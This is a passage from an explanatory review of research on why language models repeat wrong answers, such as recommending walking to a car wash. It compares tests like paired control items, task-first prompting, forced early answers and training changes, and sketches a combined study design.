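It is 1 for a model that always follows the condition and 0 for a model that ignores it, including one that always picks the cautious option. The table gives results from their 100 pairs of everyday decisions.

| Respondent | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
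| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the conflict items alone, but fourth when the controls were included. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which these same people had agreed.

Models still had the most trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They chose the necessary option on 73% of those items, compared with at least 92% on the other kinds. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. The models predate August 2026 and ran at their default reasoning settings, so the figures don't show how newer models perform or what more reasoning effort would change.

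Running the pairs at several levels of reasoning effort gives a sharper test. Selectivity should rise with effort if the models only needed more reasoning, and stay low if a habit persists despite the reasoning. If effort merely makes a model more cautious, it will improve on the conflict items and get worse on the controls. For the invented word problem, a suitable control would change the overlooked sentence so that 42 becomes the right answer.

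Good pairs are hard to write. In an earlier set by Li and colleagues, only four of 100 audited rewrites were close enough to the originals to meet their later standard. Grading can also introduce errors. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to control items as wrong because it applied the condition where it no longer held.

### Impossible tasks and a human baseline

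*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to 1,145 tasks that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task included numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models failed more often on tasks with more distracting numbers.

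Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. They asked four models about tasks the models had failed, without the misleading framing, and the models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. However, the researchers repeated only the tasks on which a model had already mentioned the problem and gone ahead anyway. DeepSeek-R1 didn't mention the problem on 60% of the tasks, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had the necessary knowledge for those.

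The failure rates also depend on how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. They rewrote candidate tasks until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that produced failures. They say the set exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how common those weaknesses are. They also report that the weaker open models tend to fail on the same tasks, but models that fail often will share many failures by chance. If two models each failed 90% of tasks and their failures were unrelated, both would fail 82% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If each failed half of the tasks, the figure would be 33%.

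The company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the car wash question for Wunderlich, and 71.5% chose driving. The other 28.5% gave the same answer as most models, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the question itself.

This baseline comes from Wunderlich, who wrote for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers. People had to press one of two buttons, and some may not have read the question. The result would also have been 71.5% if 43% had understood the question and the other 57% had pressed a button at random. A control question about buying a gift card at the car wash would have helped detect random answers, because people who press at random would choose "drive" about half the time there too.

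### Stating the task before answering

Another test keeps the question the same but tells the model to write down the goal before it answers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions. One set told the model to work through the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result. Another gave it facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway at home.

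| Instructions | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and car | 6 |
| Adviser, with the four headings | 17 |
| Adviser, with both | 19 |

What the model wrote under "Task" predicted whether its answer was correct. With the four headings alone, it wrote in all 17 correct responses that the car had to get to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

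In a follow-up with the same four headings, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then placed the headings inside the much longer instructions of an interview-coaching product. Accuracy fell to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer instructions included "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model answer before stating the task. In one case, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

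The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing only that instruction. The longer prompt also gave the model a word limit and the role of a job candidate. And the follow-up didn't include a short prompt without the headings, so it can't show how many of the 100 correct answers Sonnet 4.6 would have given anyway.

It is debatable whether the headings count as more reasoning. They add no facts, but the model itself writes the sentence about the car, which influences everything that follows, so in that sense it reasons its way to the answer. The model also seems to have had the necessary knowledge already. With no instructions, it corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, although that question gives away most of the answer.

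The adviser instructions alone raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds but produced no correct answers. Adding the headings raised it only to 7.9 seconds and produced 17 correct answers, so the amount of text doesn't explain the improvement. The "Task" heading works more like a cue, because it directs attention to the purpose of the trip, which the model had neglected. The result shows that a particular kind of reasoning can correct the error, but not that a higher effort setting would lead the model to reason that way.

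The cue doesn't work for every model. In the later study, Jo found that Qwen3-8B answered "walk" on all 40 sampled attempts with the same headings, with thinking on or off. One attempt's trace includes a brief passage about where the car might be but doesn't settle the question.

To test whether a prompt improves reasoning or just gives the model a cue, researchers can add a control item and a set of unrelated headings that produces equally long responses. If the four headings make a model recommend driving even when the user just wants a gift card, they have only changed its preference. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on four models with their paired items. Of the 12 combinations, only telling DeepSeek-R1 to break the goal into steps reliably improved selectivity, by four percentage points. Having GPT-5.4 list the necessary conditions left its score on the conflict items unchanged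 and made it needlessly cautious on another 5% of the controls. However, most of these models already did well on the conflict items, so they had little room to improve.

### Forcing an answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also look for the point in a reasoning trace at which the wrong answer takes hold. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, describe one method. They let a model write its full trace, cut it after each sentence, and make the model answer immediately from what it has written so far. This gives a sequence of answers

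A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ,

where A₀ is the answer before any reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after the full trace. If model C gives 42 at A₀ and at every later point, the trace has not changed its answer. If 42 first appears after the sentence in which the model restates the problem, the restatement is the likely source of the error.

Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% covers several kinds of task, including choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed, and multiple-choice questions, where it changed about half the time. An answer that never changes may have been right from the start, so the 32% doesn't measure how often reasoning fails to correct an error.

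Forecasting questions gave a similar result. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's immediate answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of test questions. On those questions, reasoning mainly made the leading answer more probable. Reasoning raised accuracy by just 1.9 percentage points, which is roughly what one would expect if it leads the model to settle on the answer it already favoured.

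Other studies found that the answer forms later. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model that eventually solved a problem had the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. The model could rarely solve these problems without any steps (1.5% accuracy). Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often make several temporary guesses, then settle on a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends.

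These results are compatible if the point at which a model settles on an answer depends on the task. A model can pick a tool or a plausible forecast without writing anything, but it has to work through the steps of a long calculation to get the answer. Running the same problem at several effort levels would therefore help explain the repeated 42. If the cause is a training prior, 42 should appear at or near the start and survive the later steps. If the cause is insufficient reasoning, 57 should replace 42 when the trace continues for long enough.

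The method has two weaknesses. Interrupting a model forces it to answer, so 42 may be a guess that it would have gone on to test. Answers also fluctuate, and Datta and colleagues counted about three brief changes per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Recording probabilities helps with both problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a version of the method that measures the probability of every answer option at each cut. Researchers could then see the probability of 42 falling before another answer overtakes it.

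An early answer can also be detected in a model's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on these activations. In some cases, it could predict whether a model would use a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, 7% to 79% of decisions changed, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning trace then often justified the new decision. An early decision can therefore shape the reasoning that follows, at least for choices about tools.

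Jo tried something similar on the car wash question, using a second model that answers questions about the first model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, the second model's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of its answers on unrelated text. It was also "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so reasoning may sometimes override an early preference at a late stage. The samples are tiny, and the answers depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model.

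### Changing what the model learned

None of these tests shows directly that training caused an error. To show that, researchers have to change only the training. They could take an open model whose training data are public and train two copies, one on the original data and one without the texts that seem to teach the error. At the same effort level, the error should be weaker in the second copy if it depends on those texts, and about as strong if the model only lacks reasoning steps.

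The closest existing experiments changed broader parts of the training. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two base models, and Le had small models inherit weights that held outdated facts. A habit such as recommending short walks probably comes from a huge number of texts, and removing them would also remove much useful knowledge. Training a large model twice is very expensive, and a small one may not reason well enough to show what more reasoning can do.

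Correcting an error through training doesn't show what caused it. A developer who trains a model on hundreds of car wash questions will probably remove the error whether it came from a habit, a missing step or a natural trap. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) added deliberate mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Their models then did 43% to 60% better after a misleading conversation than models trained without the mistakes. This shows that training can make a model better at recovering from errors, but not where its errors come from.

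Researchers could learn more by teaching a small model an invented rule of thumb that is usually right, varying how many examples it sees, and testing it on questions where the rule fails. Because they would know the source and strength of this habit, they could measure how much reasoning the model needs to overcome it. They would still need to check the result on larger models and on habits that developed unintentionally.

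### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the tests to the repeated answer of 42, when the answer key gives 57. "Training prior" here means a strong habit that reasoning doesn't overcome, and "natural mistake" means the question's wording would mislead most readers.

| Test | Training prior | Insufficient reasoning | Natural mistake | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More effort on the same weights | 42 holds or gains share | 57 replaces 42 | 42 falls if the model rereads the wording | 42 holds or gains share |
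| Conflict and control items | Same answer to both at every effort level | Answers separate as effort rises | People also confuse the two | Answers separate, but one looks wrong |
| Stating the task first | Little change | 57 becomes more common | 57 becomes more common, for people too | 42 remains |
| Forced early answers | 42 from the start to the end | Early guesses give way to 57 | 42 appears once the model misreads the wording | 42 follows from sound steps |
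| Models from another developer | Fewer answer 42, unless they share the habit | They answer 57 if they reason enough | They often answer 42 | The most accurate ones answer 42 |
| People | Mostly 57 | Mostly 57, given time | Often 42 | Careful solvers answer 42 |
| Changed training texts | 42 becomes more or less common with the texts | Little change | Little change | Little change |

No single row separates all four explanations. The predictions are also tendencies, not strict rules, because reasoning overcomes a weak habit, which then looks like insufficient reasoning in most rows.

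### An illustrative design

A single study could combine most of these tests. Suppose researchers prepare 100 conflict items and a control for each, which makes 200 questions. They put every question to three generations of one model family, at four effort levels, 20 times each:

200 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 48,000 responses.

This experiment would cost about $2,400 at the 5 cents per problem that Yang and colleagues paid for single answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 12,000 responses at the top level alone would cost about $45,000 at the $3.76 per attempt that Waugh paid for GPT-5.2's highest setting, though short word problems should cost far less than Waugh's puzzles.

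Before any model is tested, two people solve each question independently, and the researchers drop or repair those on which the solvers disagree with each other or with the key. Another 200 people answer 20 questions each, which gives 20 human answers per question. Nobody sees both versions of the same item. A model from a second developer, about as accurate as the newest of the three, answers all the questions at the same four levels, which adds 16,000 responses.

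The researchers may want to choose questions on which the oldest model, A, already repeats a wrong answer. They could ask it each candidate question five times at low effort and keep those that get the same wrong answer at least four times. But some questions will pass this test by chance. A question on which model A gives the wrong answer half the time has a 19% chance of passing. If it passes, its error rate will be at least 80% in the selection sample but about 50% in any new sample. If the researchers compared the selection sample with new answers at high effort, reasoning would appear to have removed about 30 percentage points of error on that question even if it had no effect. They therefore have to discard the selection sample and draw new answers at every effort level, including the lowest.

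Every attempt also needs a new conversation, because twenty attempts in the same one could produce the same answer only because the model copied its first. Nam and colleagues found that a wrong answer earlier in the conversation reduced the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 40% on spatial and programming problems.

For each response, the researchers record the answer, the number of reasoning tokens and whether the trace finished. They set the token limit well above the longest traces in a trial run. If a model doesn't reason more at a higher setting, they can't count that setting as more effort.

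Twenty attempts per question are enough to classify most errors. A wrong answer that a model gives on 70% of attempts will make up more than half of a sample of 20 about 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for one that it gives on 30% of attempts. The precision of an average depends more on the number of questions than on the number of responses to each. If the effect of effort varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average over 100 conflict items has a standard error of 4 points, and the study could detect an average change of about 10 points.

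Suppose the chosen wrong answers make up 70% of responses to the conflict items at both the lowest and the highest effort, in all three generations. Suppose also that the traces finish and grow longer with effort, that the models give the same answers to the controls, where those answers are right, and that the second developer's model and most people answer the conflict items correctly. That pattern would strongly favour a training prior specific to the family. If the wrong answers instead fell to 5% at the highest effort in every generation while the controls stayed correct, insufficient reasoning would be the better explanation, although a habit could still have produced the errors at low effort.

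If people and the second developer's model made the same mistakes, the questions themselves would be the most likely cause. The models could still have learned the mistakes from human writing, but only changes to the training data could test that. If an answer marked wrong became more common with more reasoning, and the most accurate models agreed on it, the researchers should check the answer key again, even though two people had approved it.

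Mixed results are more likely than any of these. Suppose the average share of wrong answers falls from 70% to 35%. More reasoning may have halved the share on every question, or it may have eliminated wrong answers on half the questions and left the rest unchanged. Researchers could tell which happened from the 20 attempts per question, because most questions would have wrong-answer shares near 35% in the first case and near either 0% or 70% in the second. The second pattern would fit the view that the outcome depends on what the model lacks, if the researchers had predicted which questions belong in each group.

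The three generations can also be compared. If model C doesn't make an error even at the lowest effort, where it writes no reasoning, then its training probably changed its first guess. If it makes the error as often as model A at low effort but stops making it sooner as effort rises, later training probably improved how it reasons. If A, B and C all make the error until they have written about the same number of tokens, the model's generation matters less than the length of its reasoning.
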